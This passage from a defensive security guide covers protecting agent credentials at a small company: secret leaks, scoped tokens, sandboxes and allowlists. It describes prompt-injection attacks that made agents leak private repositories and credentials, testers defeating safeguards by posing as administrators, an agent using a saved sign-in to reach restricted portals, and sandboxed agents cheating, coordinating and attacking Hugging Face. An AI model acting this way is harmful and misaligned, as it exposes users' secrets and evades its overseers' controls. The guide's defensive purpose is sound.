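Agents have added a new place for secrets to leak, the MCP configuration file. This file specifies which MCP servers an agent starts and how it logs in to them. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025, and 2,117 of them were valid when it checked. Setup instructions for popular servers often put the key directly in the file, and users then commit the file with the rest of the project.

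Claude Code's permission prompts have caused similar leaks. When a user approves a command and chooses "don't ask again", Claude Code saves the approval in a settings file, and the saved command may include a password. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) reports that the security company Apiiro traced 2,539 different secrets in 1,994 public repositories to these approvals. Developers have little reason to check the file, because the option appears only to save them from approving the command again.

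Copperbeck can keep secrets out of its configuration files by having each file name an environment variable, which the company's password manager fills in when the agent starts. The company should also list its local settings files in `.gitignore`, which tells Git what to leave out, although Git will keep tracking any file that someone has already committed. The agent may still be able to read a secret stored in an environment variable.

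Making a repository private doesn't solve the problem either. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. The internal repositories presumably belong to organizations that let GitGuardian scan them, so they may not resemble those of a five-person company. Still, it is plausible that, as GitGuardian suggests, developers take less care when they expect only colleagues to read the code. Agents read the code too, and they can use a secret they find there, either by mistake, as at PocketOS, or because of an injected instruction.

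Secrets also end up in chat messages and tickets. GitGuardian found that 28% of incidents inside organizations occurred entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira. It rated 57% of those as critical, compared with 44% of incidents found only in code. Copperbeck's support agent reads every ticket, including one in which a clinic's receptionist has pasted a password to get help faster, and a scanner that covers only GitHub will not find that password.

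### What a repository scanner misses

Some credentials leak without being written to any file. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, searched the text and code of 17,022 skills, randomly sampled from the public marketplace SkillsMP, and found 3,156 that showed signs of handling credentials. They ran each of these with Claude Code in an isolated container stocked with fake credentials, three times on an ordinary task and then three times with content that included an instruction to reveal the key. Three of the researchers reviewed the 1,427 skills that showed suspicious behavior.

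Researchers confirmed credential leaks in 520 agent skills, about 3% of their sample, and found 1,708 separate issues in them. The leak was deliberate in 83 skills and the result of carelessness in the other 437. Those 437 skills had 1,371 issues, of which 1,007 (73.5%) came from debug messages and other output.

In the typical mistake, a developer adds a line that prints a token to check that a login works, then forgets to remove the line. In an ordinary program, the token appears in a terminal window and scrolls away. When an agent runs the program, the harness adds the printed text to the prompt, so the token becomes part of the conversation. One skill for Google Workspace printed both the access token and the refresh token, which a program can use to obtain new access tokens.

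A repository scanner can't detect a skill that prints the user's secrets, because the skill's files contain only the instruction to print them, not the secrets. Even a perfect scan of skill files would find at most the 249 issues in which a developer had written a credential into the skill, or 18% of the careless issues. Scanning the user's repository would find none of those 249.

Chen and colleagues call 89.6% of the affected skills exploitable, but in most of these the credential had only reached the agent's output. An attacker would still need a way to obtain it, such as prompt injection or access to the saved conversation. The study covers a single marketplace, so the 3% may not hold elsewhere, but passing printed output into the prompt is part of how coding agents work.

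Skills are only one way for a secret to enter the transcript, which is the record of a session's prompts, tool calls and results. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) notes that error messages, failing tests and logs also enter it. If a test can't connect to Copperbeck's database, the error message may include the full connection string, including the password. The agent may also open a settings file, or Ruth may paste in a key to save time. The secret then reaches the model's server, and it may also stay on the laptop, because many harnesses save the transcript there.

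Each copy of a secret on a laptop is another chance for it to be stolen. GitGuardian examined data stolen by Shai-Hulud 2, malware that spread through npm packages and collected secrets from the machines that installed them. Across 6,943 machines it found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. The malware didn't search the folders where agents keep their memory, so the real number of copies was probably higher.

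Copperbeck can keep most of its important secrets out of transcripts with a few habits. Developers can test with credentials that open only a test database, so their laptops hold no valuable credentials. Scripts can confirm that a key is present without printing it. The team can set the harness's permissions to stop the agent from opening files that hold secrets, though a shell command may still read them unless a sandbox blocks it. Staff should never paste a live key into a prompt. The team needs a separate filter to remove secrets from stored action logs.

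GitHub (2025) scans what agents send to public repositories through its hosted MCP server and blocks any secret it recognizes. This could stop an injected instruction to paste a token into a public comment, but not one to send it to another website. Text scanners also have trouble with images. Markovic (2026) reports that AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal screenshots from more than 300 organizations to public GitHub repositories, including images of billing records. A scanner that looks for key formats in text would have missed all of them.

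### What to do after a leak

A leaked key can do damage within minutes. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), a sponsored article by a GitGuardian employee, describes an intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in November 2026. An attacker's AI agent searched public GitHub, found a leaked login for a Microsoft cloud account and, five minutes after starting the search, began copying data from the victim's store of keys. Some of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of the interface, but the agent corrected them in about 28 seconds. According to an FBI alert the article cites about the same attack software, some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

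Both times start when the attack starts, not when the key leaks, so they don't show how long a key typically stays on GitHub before someone abuses it. Still, a team that finds a leaked key should assume that someone else has it too. Suppose Ruth's agent has pushed an AWS key to a public repository. The order of the response matters:

1. **Revoke and replace the key.** Ruth creates a new key, puts it wherever the product needs it and disables the old one. If that will take more than a few minutes, she should disable the old key first. The appointment software may stop working for a while, but a stranger with the key could do far more harm.
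2. **Check the access records.** Ruth looks at what the key did between the leak and its revocation, searching for unfamiliar addresses, large downloads and new accounts. New accounts and keys are especially important, because an attacker who has created one can get back in after the old key stops working. A clean record is only partly reassuring, since many services don't log every read of stored data by default.
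3. **Clean the history.** Ruth removes the key from the current files and, if it is worth the trouble, from the earlier versions. This means rewriting every later commit, and her colleagues then need fresh copies of the repository.

Cleaning up leaked copies comes last because a revoked key is harmless wherever it remains. Cleanup matters more when the leak also includes information that can't be revoked, such as patients' names.

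Developers often delete an exposed key and commit the change, but the key remains in the previous commit, in colleagues' copies and in any forks, which are copies of the repository under other people's accounts. After Chen and colleagues reported their findings, developers removed credentials from 107 repositories, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent forks. Taking an exposed server offline is also not enough. GitGuardian found that some credentials from such servers still worked after the owners had taken them offline.

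A team also can't count on the service that issued a key to revoke it. GitHub forwards many of the tokens it finds to the companies that issued them, but as Truffle Security points out, it doesn't require those companies to act. One AWS key that still worked in July 2026 was in a file last changed in November 2009.

Many owners never revoke leaked secrets. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and 64% still worked. Half of the working credentials in Truffle Security's scan had been public for more than 784 days. Some of these keys probably open only test accounts, but GitGuardian also suggests that companies leave leaked keys in place because they don't know what will break if they replace them. Copperbeck has only a few dozen secrets, so it can record where it uses each one and practice replacing the most important before it has to do so in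 a hurry. It can also use credentials that expire automatically, so that a leaked one stops working even if nobody notices the leak.

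## Giving each agent its own narrow credentials

Secret scanning keeps credentials out of files where they don't belong, but an agent still needs some credentials to do its work. If a credential grants more access than the agent needs, as the domain token at PocketOS did, a single mistake or injected instruction can affect everything the credential covers. A small team can reduce this risk by giving each agent its own account and a credential that covers only its task.

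### How one login exposed private repositories

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that worked because an agent's login was too broad. Invariant Labs, which sells security tools for agents, staged the attack with demonstration repositories. Its researchers used GitHub's MCP server to connect Anthropic's Claude Desktop app to a GitHub account with one public repository and several private ones.

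Anyone can report a problem in a public repository, so the researchers filed a report in a game's repository that contained instructions for an agent. They then asked Claude to look at the repository's open reports. Claude read the planted one, opened the private repositories and copied details from them into a public pull request. The details included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

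The MCP server worked as its developers intended, and the attacker needed no login to the private repositories. The agent's one credential covered both those repositories and the one where strangers could write.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) uses the same server to show how much of this access was unnecessary. With a classic GitHub token that has the `repo` scope, an agent can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. To summarize one repository's open reports, it needs only two read-only tools in that repository. If the token had allowed only that access, the planted instructions would still have reached the model, but GitHub would have refused to open the private repositories.

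### Separating Copperbeck's agents

At the moment, Copperbeck's seven agents mostly use logins that belong to its employees, or keys that several programs share.

The company starts by giving each agent its own account. On GitHub, this can be a machine user, an ordinary account that a program uses. GitHub attributes every action to the account that took it, so a deletion by Ruth's agent would appear under a name such as `ruth-agent`. According to GitHub's terms of service, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such terms, a person may keep one free machine account alongside a free personal one, which is enough for Copperbeck's five developers. Creating a fine-grained token in Ruth's own account is quicker, but GitHub would then keep recording the agent's actions as hers.

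A separate account also limits every token created from it. If `ruth-agent` can open only the booking software's repository, none of its tokens can open any other private repository. Copperbeck should check its organization's default permissions first, since they may let every member read every repository.

None of this helps if the agent can still reach Ruth's own logins. Wang and colleagues rebuilt a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent got into Australian government health portals. In their version, the browser had a saved sign-in that the task didn't require. The five models used it to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, and in none of the 30 control sessions. Ruth's agent should therefore run under a separate user account on the laptop, or in a sandbox that can't open her folders. In either setup, Git should find only the agent's token.

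Next, Copperbeck narrows what each token permits, using GitHub's fine-grained tokens. Every coding agent starts with a token that can read the code and issues in one repository. A developer who wants the agent to upload a fix switches to a second token, which can also write code and open pull requests. Neither token can edit workflows, the instructions that the build system follows. Permission to write code covers the whole repository, so Copperbeck also needs a GitHub rule that blocks changes to the main version until a colleague has reviewed them.

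Teams can't rely on an agent to choose the smaller permission. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. People don't choose carefully either. Another study cited in the same paper found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more permissions than necessary. Copperbeck can share a link that opens GitHub's token page with the right permissions already filled in, so the five developers don't each have to choose them.

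The coding agents also lose their access to the live product. Copperbeck creates a second AWS account for testing, with its own database of invented patients, and gives the agents logins only for that account. If Ruth needs to investigate a problem on the live servers, she logs in herself from a terminal that the agents can't use.

Each credential should also expire. A token created through one of GitHub's shareable links lasts 30 days unless the team chooses another period, up to 366 days, or no expiry. If a thief copies a token at a random point in its life and nobody notices, the thief can use it for half its lifetime on average, which is 15 days for a 30-day token and half an hour for a one-hour token. Expiry limits the harm from a theft but doesn't prevent it, since half an hour is still long enough to copy a database.

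The table compares the credentials before and after these changes. It lists the publishing job separately because Copperbeck removes the agent from it.

| Agent or job | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent, one per laptop | Its user's GitHub login, for every repository; its user's AWS login, for the live servers and database | Its own GitHub account, with a 30-day token for one repository, read-only unless the task needs more; a login for the test AWS account |
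| Build agent | Every key in the build job, including the AWS key for publishing | A GitHub token for one run, which can read code, comment and upload repairs for review; its own key for the language model |
| Publishing job, without an agent | The same AWS key, stored in GitHub with no expiry date | An AWS token for one job, available only when publishing accepted code |
| Support agent | A colleague's AWS key, for all clinics' records; an administrator's login to the ticket system | Its own ticket-system account; records only for the clinic that sent the ticket; replies only to that clinic |

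Most databases can't determine which ticket the support agent is working on, so Copperbeck writes a small tool that looks up the clinic from the ticket and returns only that clinic's records. The model must not be able to supply the clinic's name, because a ticket with injected instructions could then make it request another clinic's patient records.

Finally, Copperbeck writes down who can revoke each credential, because the person who created it may be on vacation when it leaks.

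| Credential | Who can revoke it | When it expires |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent's GitHub token | The developer who runs the agent, or an owner of the GitHub organization | After 30 days |
| Build agent's GitHub token | Anyone who can cancel the job | When the job ends |
| Build agent's model key | The administrator of the model account | No automatic expiry; replace every 90 days |
| Publishing job's AWS access | The AWS administrator | The token expires with the job, but the permission to request one remains |
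| Support agent's ticket-system key | The ticket system's administrator | No automatic expiry; replace every 90 days |

Copperbeck should name two people for each row and have both of them try revoking the credential once, because the method isn't always obvious. For a GitHub App (a program registered with GitHub), GitHub says an organization's owner can deactivate all of the app's tokens in that organization by uninstalling it. For a deploy key, an SSH key that opens a single repository, GitHub directs the repository's administrator to a different settings page.

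### Four ways credentials fail

Ganesan sorts the failures behind five incidents into four classes, and Copperbeck's changes address each of them.

| Failure | What goes wrong | What Copperbeck does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable secrets | The agent, or any program running beside it, can copy a secret that works from anywhere | Keeps employees' logins out of reach; uses short-lived tokens |
| Safeguards inside the agent | Text that misleads the agent can also defeat its protections | Relies on limits that GitHub, AWS or the ticket system enforces |
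| Excessive scope | The credential allows more than the task needs, or lasts longer | Limits it to one repository or service, read-only by default, without live data and with an expiry date |
| Missing attribution | The service can't distinguish the agent from the person | Gives each agent its own account |

The GitHub MCP leak resulted mostly from excessive scope. In the Nx attack of 2025, malicious versions of a popular software package took 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines because the malware could read the secrets stored there. According to Ganesan, the malware also started AI tools it found on those machines and had them search for secrets.

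SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes an April 2026 attack on build agents that could read secrets and had weak safeguards. The security engineer Aonan Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University demonstrated it on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub by hiding instructions in ordinary GitHub text, such as a comment or the title of a proposed change. The agents followed the instructions, found credentials in the environment where they were running and published them through GitHub. With two of the three products, the victim didn't have to do anything, because the build system starts the agent automatically when such text arrives.

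All three companies confirmed the findings, but their responses left the agents with much the same access. Google added warnings to its agent's standing instructions. Anthropic blocked one of the tools used in the attack, and Guan said the method would still work in principle. GitHub called the problem a known limitation of its design. Copperbeck therefore can't wait for a vendor to fix this. Instead, it moves publishing into a separate job, so that the job that reads strangers' text has little worth stealing. The build agent still needs a key for the language model, so Copperbeck gives it its own key with a low spending limit.

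NVIDIA's security testers reached similar conclusions after attacking various agents for six months. *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that they routinely got around safeguards that depended on instructions or on a second model, sometimes just by telling the agent that they were administrators or were debugging it. In some cases, network limits stopped them from sending credentials out directly, so they persuaded the agent to reveal them in the chat.

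The testers also found keys in environment variables, which an agent can print with a single command. They recommend giving the agent a short-lived, narrow token instead and revoking it as soon as the task ends.

### Credentials that last for one job

Copperbeck's publishing job used to need a permanent AWS key, stored in GitHub. It can now request a temporary one through OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one service vouch for a program to another. GitHub's *OpenID Connect* page describes the exchange:

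1. Copperbeck tells AWS once which GitHub jobs may use a particular role, meaning a set of permissions.
2. Each time a job runs, GitHub produces a signed statement that identifies the repository, the workflow and other details of the job.
3. The job sends this statement to AWS, which compares it with the conditions that Copperbeck set.
4. If they match, AWS returns a token that works only until the job ends.

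Nobody has to store or replace an AWS key, and a repository scanner has no key to find. The protection depends on how narrowly Copperbeck writes the conditions. If AWS trusts every job in the repository, the build agent's job can request the publishing token too. The conditions should instead require a specific environment, a label such as `prod` that GitHub includes in the signed statement, and Copperbeck should use that environment only for publishing. It should also have GitHub require a colleague's approval before any job runs there. Otherwise, someone who could edit the workflow could add the label to another job.

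A build job can access GitHub itself with the token that GitHub creates when the job starts. An agent that runs elsewhere can get short-lived tokens through a GitHub App. According to GitHub's *Managing deploy keys*, these tokens can be limited to a single repository and to read-only access, and they aren't tied to any employee's account, so the agent keeps its access when somebody leaves.

CNOE, an open-source project, replaced its GitHub agent's personal token with a GitHub App, and *GitHub App Authentication for the GitHub Agent* (2026) compares the two. The personal token lasted 30 to 90 days, and someone had to replace it by hand. Now a program uses the app's private key to get a token that lasts 60 minutes, and gets a new one five minutes before it expires. GitHub's records now show the app's name instead of a person's.

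The private key, however, never expires. A thief who copies it can keep creating tokens until someone removes the key, so the one-hour limit protects CNOE only if the agent can't read the key. The simplest way to ensure that is to have a separate program hold the key.

### Keeping the secret in a separate process

The agent sends its requests, with no credential attached, to a program called a credential broker. The broker checks where each request is going, adds the credential, forwards the request and returns the reply. The model never receives the credential, so it can't print it, paste it into a comment or give it to someone who asks. Claude Code's hosted sessions handle the GitHub login this way.

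On a laptop, the broker has to run under a different user account from the agent. With many MCP servers, the model calls tools without seeing a key, as it would with a broker, but the agent can often open the settings file that holds the key. Few of these servers use OAuth, so Copperbeck will often have to create a separate, narrow key for a server and store it where the agent can't read it.

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested Corvic Security Vault, a commercial broker made by their employer, Corvic AI. On 27 September 2026 they ran 16 checks from inside Corvic's environment for agent code, using connections to GitHub and to FRED, an economic data service. All 16 results matched their predictions.

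The request to GitHub succeeded even though the code that sent it had no key. The researchers found no secret in the environment variables, in 12 places where programs usually store credentials, or in the code's own copy of the request. They also sent requests to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and none had received the secret. A request to OpenAI failed because it had no login, which suggests that the vault didn't send the GitHub login to OpenAI.

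This is a small test, and only the GitHub half showed the vault adding a valid secret while keeping it hidden. FRED rejected its request because someone had set up the vault to send the key in a header instead of the web address, where FRED expects it. The researchers report this failure and count it separately from the 16 checks. They did not test redirects from one site to another or try to misuse the vault through prompt injection.

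Hiding a secret also doesn't reduce what it permits. Kenney and colleagues rated several threats before and after adding the vault, on a scale up to 25. They judged that the risk from a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the risk from a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. A broker would not have prevented the GitHub MCP leak, because the agent sent all its requests to GitHub, where the login was valid. Copperbeck should therefore narrow its tokens first, then add a broker for those that remain valuable. Someone who breaks into the broker can still copy its secrets and use them elsewhere. Ganesan's design for hardware-bound keys is meant to prevent this, but it hasn't been built.

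### How enforced limits compare with instructions

Wang and colleagues provide some of the best available evidence on whether enforced limits work better than instructions to an agent. They reran many of the incidents they had rebuilt, this time with defenses taken from the original reports or the vendors' fixes. The table combines the results for the five models.

| Defense | Harmful sessions | Share |
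|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 | 13% |
| Checks at the tool layer, such as lists of allowed actions, scoped credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 | 4% |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 0% |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | 0% |

Harm occurred in a much smaller share of sessions with enforced checks than with instructions, but two models account for nearly all of the difference. With Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, harm occurred in 21 of 78 sessions with instructions and 10 of 288 with checks at the tool layer. For the other three models, the rate was about 4% with either defense. With enforced checks, the rate was between 2% and 5% for all five models, so a team that changes models often, or doesn't know how well its model follows instructions, has more reason to prefer them.

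The comparison is rough, because the researchers didn't test every defense on the same incidents. When they changed the form of an action so that it no longer matched a check at the tool layer, harm rose to 98 of 352 sessions. They also grouped scoped credentials with other checks, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of credential scope. A token without permission to delete should be harder to get around than a filter that looks for the word "delete", because the service refuses the operation however the agent phrases it, but these figures don't test that.

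### What narrow credentials leave open

An agent can still do damage within its scope. Ruth's agent can upload a bad repair, and the support agent can cancel the wrong appointments at the clinic it is helping. A credential for one database prevents the agent from deleting other databases, but the agent can still delete the wrong records in the one it has access to.

Narrow credentials that may look harmless on their own can also be dangerous in combination, so Copperbeck should review all of an agent's permissions together. Parkinson and colleagues point to the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent has private data, text from strangers and a way to send information out. The support agent needs all three to do its job. Limiting it to one clinic's records and to replies to that clinic doesn't remove the combination, but it leaves an attacker much less to steal.

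Some services don't offer a suitable token. Railway apparently can't limit a token to particular operations, and many smaller services issue one key that does everything. Even GitHub's fine-grained tokens can't access its package storage, and outside contractors can't use them in a company's repositories. For those tasks, Copperbeck can create a classic token from a machine account that has access to only one repository. If a service offers nothing similar, the company can open a second account with only test data, put a broker that accepts only a short list of requests in front of the service, or leave the task to a person.

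Narrow tokens also make some legitimate tasks fail. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts with a read-only token to summarize reports, then needs write access to fix a failing build, and then needs access to another repository. Invariant Labs also criticizes rigid token permissions, but it sells an alternative, a rule that restricts the agent to one repository per session. Parkinson and colleagues propose giving agents temporary extra access at a cost that rises with the power of the access and with repeated requests. They have not yet shown how well this would work.

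Little evidence exists on how many tasks fail because of narrow scopes. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6-luna finished 57 of 120 tasks (48%) with checks at the tool layer and 94 of 234 (40%) without any defense, so the checks did not obviously lower the completion rate. But the two groups contained different tasks, and few of them resemble ordinary development work.

At Copperbeck, Ruth may get tired of the agent's requests being refused and give it her own login again. Ready-made tokens for a few common jobs, such as reading code, uploading a fix and updating the test database, would make that less tempting. If the agent is repeatedly refused access it legitimately needs, the company should add that one permission to its usual token.

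## Isolating the agent and vetting what it installs

Narrow credentials limit what an agent can do at GitHub or AWS, but not what it does on the laptop where it runs or what it installs there. Copperbeck can limit the damage from an attack by isolating its agents, and make an attack less likely by controlling what they install.

### Five levels of isolation

This table is ordered from the weakest protection to the strongest. Setup times are rough estimates for a developer doing the work for the first time.

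| Level | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny rules in the agent's settings | Tool calls that match a rule, such as opening a file of passwords | Scripts that do the same thing in another form | 10 minutes |
| Separate user account | Access to the private files in Ruth's account | The network; files that every account can read | 1–2 hours |
| Built-in sandbox | Commands that write outside the project or contact unapproved sites | Often MCP servers and file tools; in some products, reading the rest of the disk | Minutes to turn on, an hour or two to fix what breaks |
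| Container | Access by the whole agent, MCP servers included, to files outside the container | Whatever the team puts inside; flaws in the kernel (the core of the operating system), which containers share | Half a day once, then minutes per laptop |
| Virtual machine | The same as a container, with a separate kernel | The project folder, approved sites and any login inside the machine | An hour with a ready-made product, a day without |

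The harness applies deny rules by comparing each tool call with a list before running it. A rule can stop the agent's file-reading tool from opening a password file, but the agent can also write a short script that opens it, and the harness then checks only the command that starts the script. Similarly, NVIDIA's testers found lists of approved commands weak because routine actions, such as running tests or installing a package, can execute code that an attacker supplied. Deny rules are still worth spending ten minutes on because they catch ordinary mistakes.

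When the agent runs under a separate user account, the operating system checks what the agent and every program it starts can access. Ruth creates an account called `agent` without administrator rights, gives it its own copy of the code and starts the harness there. She should first confirm that other accounts can't open her home folder, since the default differs between systems. The agent can still send its copy of the code anywhere on the internet.

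### What the built-in sandboxes cover

A coding agent's built-in sandbox also relies on the operating system to restrict each command while it runs, so the limits hold even when a command does more than its name suggests. The defaults vary considerably, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Anthropic's documentation and Cursor's *Run Modes*.

| Product | Sandbox for commands | Files | Network |
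|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | On | Commands can write only in the project and temporary folders | Off |
| Claude Code | Off | Once on, commands can write in the project and a temporary folder, and read almost the whole computer | Once on, no sites until the user approves them |
| Cursor, in its recommended mode | On for commands that can work inside it | Commands can write in the project and temporary folders; the agent can read files elsewhere without asking | A built-in list of nearly 100 domains |

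Cursor added a setting in October 2026 that makes the agent ask before it reads outside the project. Claude Code has a similar setting that keeps sandboxed commands out of the user's home folder, and Copperbeck should turn on both.

Claude Code needs two more changes. The first is to set `failIfUnavailable`, because without it Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed when a component the sandbox depends on is missing. The second is to turn on a stricter mode that prevents the agent from retrying failed commands outside the sandbox. The user normally has to approve such a retry, but if Ruth once approved every use of `curl`, a program that transfers data, that approval also covers retries of `curl` commands.

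Some ordinary tools fail inside the sandbox, and Anthropic's list of them includes Docker, most database drivers and, on a Mac, Git connections that use an SSH key. The usual fix is to exclude the affected command from the sandbox, which lets it run with the user's full access. Copperbeck's tests need a database, so its developers would soon have to exclude the test command, which runs code the agent has just written.

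### When to use a container or virtual machine

The agent and the test database can run side by side in a container, so nobody has to make that exception. Anthropic and OpenAI publish example containers with a firewall that allows only approved sites. Copperbeck can adapt one and store it with the team's code, so that all five developers get the same setup. Copperbeck shouldn't share anyone's home folder or Docker's control socket with the container, because access to the socket would give the agent control of the laptop.

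Anthropic advises against relying on the built-in sandbox alone when nobody is watching the agent, because file tools and MCP servers run outside it. A container isolates those too, but everything inside the container is still exposed. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a container without its own sandbox, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex login.

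A virtual machine provides the strongest separation and now takes little work to set up. Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in a virtual machine, is free to use on a laptop, even for commercial work. According to a University of Cambridge guide, the agent inside it can't reach files outside the project, programs on the laptop or any secrets the developer hasn't passed in. Docker says that packages the agent installs stay in the virtual machine and are deleted with it. Copperbeck could use the built-in sandbox for supervised work, and a container or virtual machine for unattended runs and for trying unfamiliar tools.

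At every level, an attack can still get out of the isolated area if someone runs the agent's code outside it. If the agent changes a test script and Ruth then runs the tests in her own terminal, the script runs with her access. Codex, Claude Code and Cursor all stop sandboxed commands from changing Git hooks, because Git would run a planted hook the next time Ruth made a commit. They can't protect test scripts the same way, since editing those is part of the agent's job. Ruth should run the tests inside the container or read the changes first.

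### Limiting where data can go

A network allowlist specifies the only domains an agent may contact. In Claude Code's sandbox, commands have no direct connection to the internet and must go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each requested domain against the list. If a planted instruction causes Ruth's agent to try to upload Copperbeck's code to an attacker's website, which isn't on the list, the proxy blocks the connection and the code stays on the laptop. The allowlist prevents this theft even if nothing detects the malicious instruction.

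When an agent had strict network limits, NVIDIA's testers couldn't connect directly to its machine and had to attack through its chat. This slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable.

The protection depends on how narrow the list is. Cursor's default list includes `github.com` and all of `googleapis.com`. Anyone can open an account on GitHub or rent storage from Google, so an attacker could receive stolen data at an approved address. Copperbeck should replace the default list with its own short one, but that list must still include GitHub, which its coding agents need. GitHub's firewall for Copilot, its own hosted agent, can allow part of a site, such as one company's pages, instead of the whole domain.

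An allowlist may also cover only some of the agent's tools. Claude Code's list applies to commands but not to its web-fetching tool, which can leak stolen text in the web addresses it requests. GitHub's firewall doesn't cover MCP servers, and GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may get around it. By default, Claude Code's proxy accepts the domain name a command supplies without checking it against the encrypted traffic, so a disguised connection may reach a site that isn't on the list.

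OpenAI applies an allowlist to its own use of Codex and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. But an approved service can still give agents a way out of a sandbox, as happened in one of OpenAI's test environments. Wang and colleagues report that in July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes that could all reach an internal package repository. Agents with an impossible task looked for a way to cheat through the repository and noticed agents from other sandboxes there. About 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

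Wang and colleagues recreated the start of this incident with 70 agents, half of which lacked a key they needed. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of those 35 posted a request for their key there. When the same line listed a read-only service, none of the 70 posted anything. In another run, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted despite a rule against messaging other agents, though a sentence about scoring in their instructions may have encouraged them. It is safer to block the agents' access to any service they don't need.

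### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In 2025, the programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, text from strangers and a way to send information out. He advised against giving all three to one agent. An allowlist restricts where the agent can send information.

Meta's "Rule of Two", from the same year, is broader. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these:

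- input from sources that the team doesn't trust
- access to private data or sensitive systems
- the ability to change things or communicate with the outside

If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't do it without supervision. Because the last item includes changes, the rule covers attempts to issue a refund or delete a record as well as data theft.

Copperbeck's support agent has all three, even with its narrower credentials. Kim and colleagues rate agents on separate scales for how far they rely on outside content, how sensitive their data is and what actions they can take, so a team can reduce one without giving up the others. The support agent has to read tickets, which leaves Copperbeck with three options:

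| Change | What the agent still does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove its access to records | Answers general questions from the help articles | A person handles every question about a booking |
| Remove its ability to send and change | Drafts replies for a colleague to send | Staff time on every ticket |
| Split the work | Reads the ticket and picks a request type from a fixed list; ordinary code then looks up the record and fills in a standard reply | Works only for common requests |

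Splitting the work is the best choice for routine tickets. A malicious ticket can still make the agent pick the wrong request type, but the ticket's text never reaches a model that can read records. This only works if the code takes the clinic's identity and address from Copperbeck's system, not from the ticket. For other tickets, the agent can draft replies. The company should display these drafts as plain text so that an image link can't leak data when a colleague opens one.

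Neither rule prevents accidents. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database could access and change a sensitive system, but no attacker had planted any text, so the Rule of Two would have allowed it to work unsupervised. Both rules are also hard to apply over time. If an agent reads a malicious web page on Monday and saves a summary in the project, another agent may read that summary on Tuesday as if the team had written it.

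### Packages, skills and MCP servers as a way in

An agent that works only on Copperbeck's own code still takes in untrusted input when it installs something. An npm package can include a script that runs during installation, and a skill can include scripts for the agent to run. An MCP server can do harm through its code or through its tool descriptions, which the model reads. Kim and colleagues use "tool poisoning" for attacks through either. Copperbeck should therefore treat every package, skill and MCP server as a stranger's program running with the agent's access.

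The Nx credential theft of 2025, also known as "s1ngularity", started with malicious packages. The Shai-Hulud worm, active in 2025 and 2026, could also spread. Ganesan describes how it stole npm and GitHub tokens, then used them to publish infected versions of packages that its victims maintained. Anyone who installed one could become the next victim. The worm could publish these versions because the publishing tokens were long-lived and worked from any machine.

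Later attacks have also targeted AI tools. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) cites two cases reported by the company Beam AI. In one, attackers put backdoored versions of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, on the Python package registry, where people and automated systems downloaded them about 47,000 times in three hours. One build system can account for many downloads, so the number of victims is unknown. In the other, the developer of postmark-mcp, an MCP server for sending email, published 15 harmless versions before adding code that secretly copied users' emails. A careful check when installing one of the earlier versions would have found nothing wrong.

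Kodathala also describes a 2025 flaw in a popular coding agent that let a repository run its own commands as soon as the agent opened it. Codex may start in read-only mode until the user marks a new folder as trusted. Ruth shouldn't mark a folder of a stranger's code as trusted outside a container.

### Why a better model helps little

Thirteen of Wang and colleagues' replications contain a malicious component, meaning a package, tool or skill that was harmful from the start or changed after the user approved it. The five models caused harm in 49% to 73% of these sessions and in none of the controls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 62% of the sessions with a malicious component, but in none of the sessions with untrusted instructions such as prompt injection.

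The likely reason is that the user had asked for the component. The agent followed the author's setup instructions, as it would for a legitimate tool. When the researchers repeated two of the scenarios 30 times each with GPT-5.6-luna, the agent ran a malicious skill's installer in 28 sessions of one scenario, and in all 30 sessions of the other it sent email through a server that added a hidden recipient. Some components cause harm whenever they are used, so the model has no real chance to avoid it.

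A check outside the model worked much better in one of these scenarios, based on a 2025 flaw in Cursor. A user approves an MCP tool, and its author later changes it. When the approval followed the tool's name, the change went unnoticed and harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions. When it followed a hash of the tool's description, harm occurred in none of 16. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a text or file, and changing even one character produces a different hash. The tool runs only if

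hash(current description) = hash(approved description)

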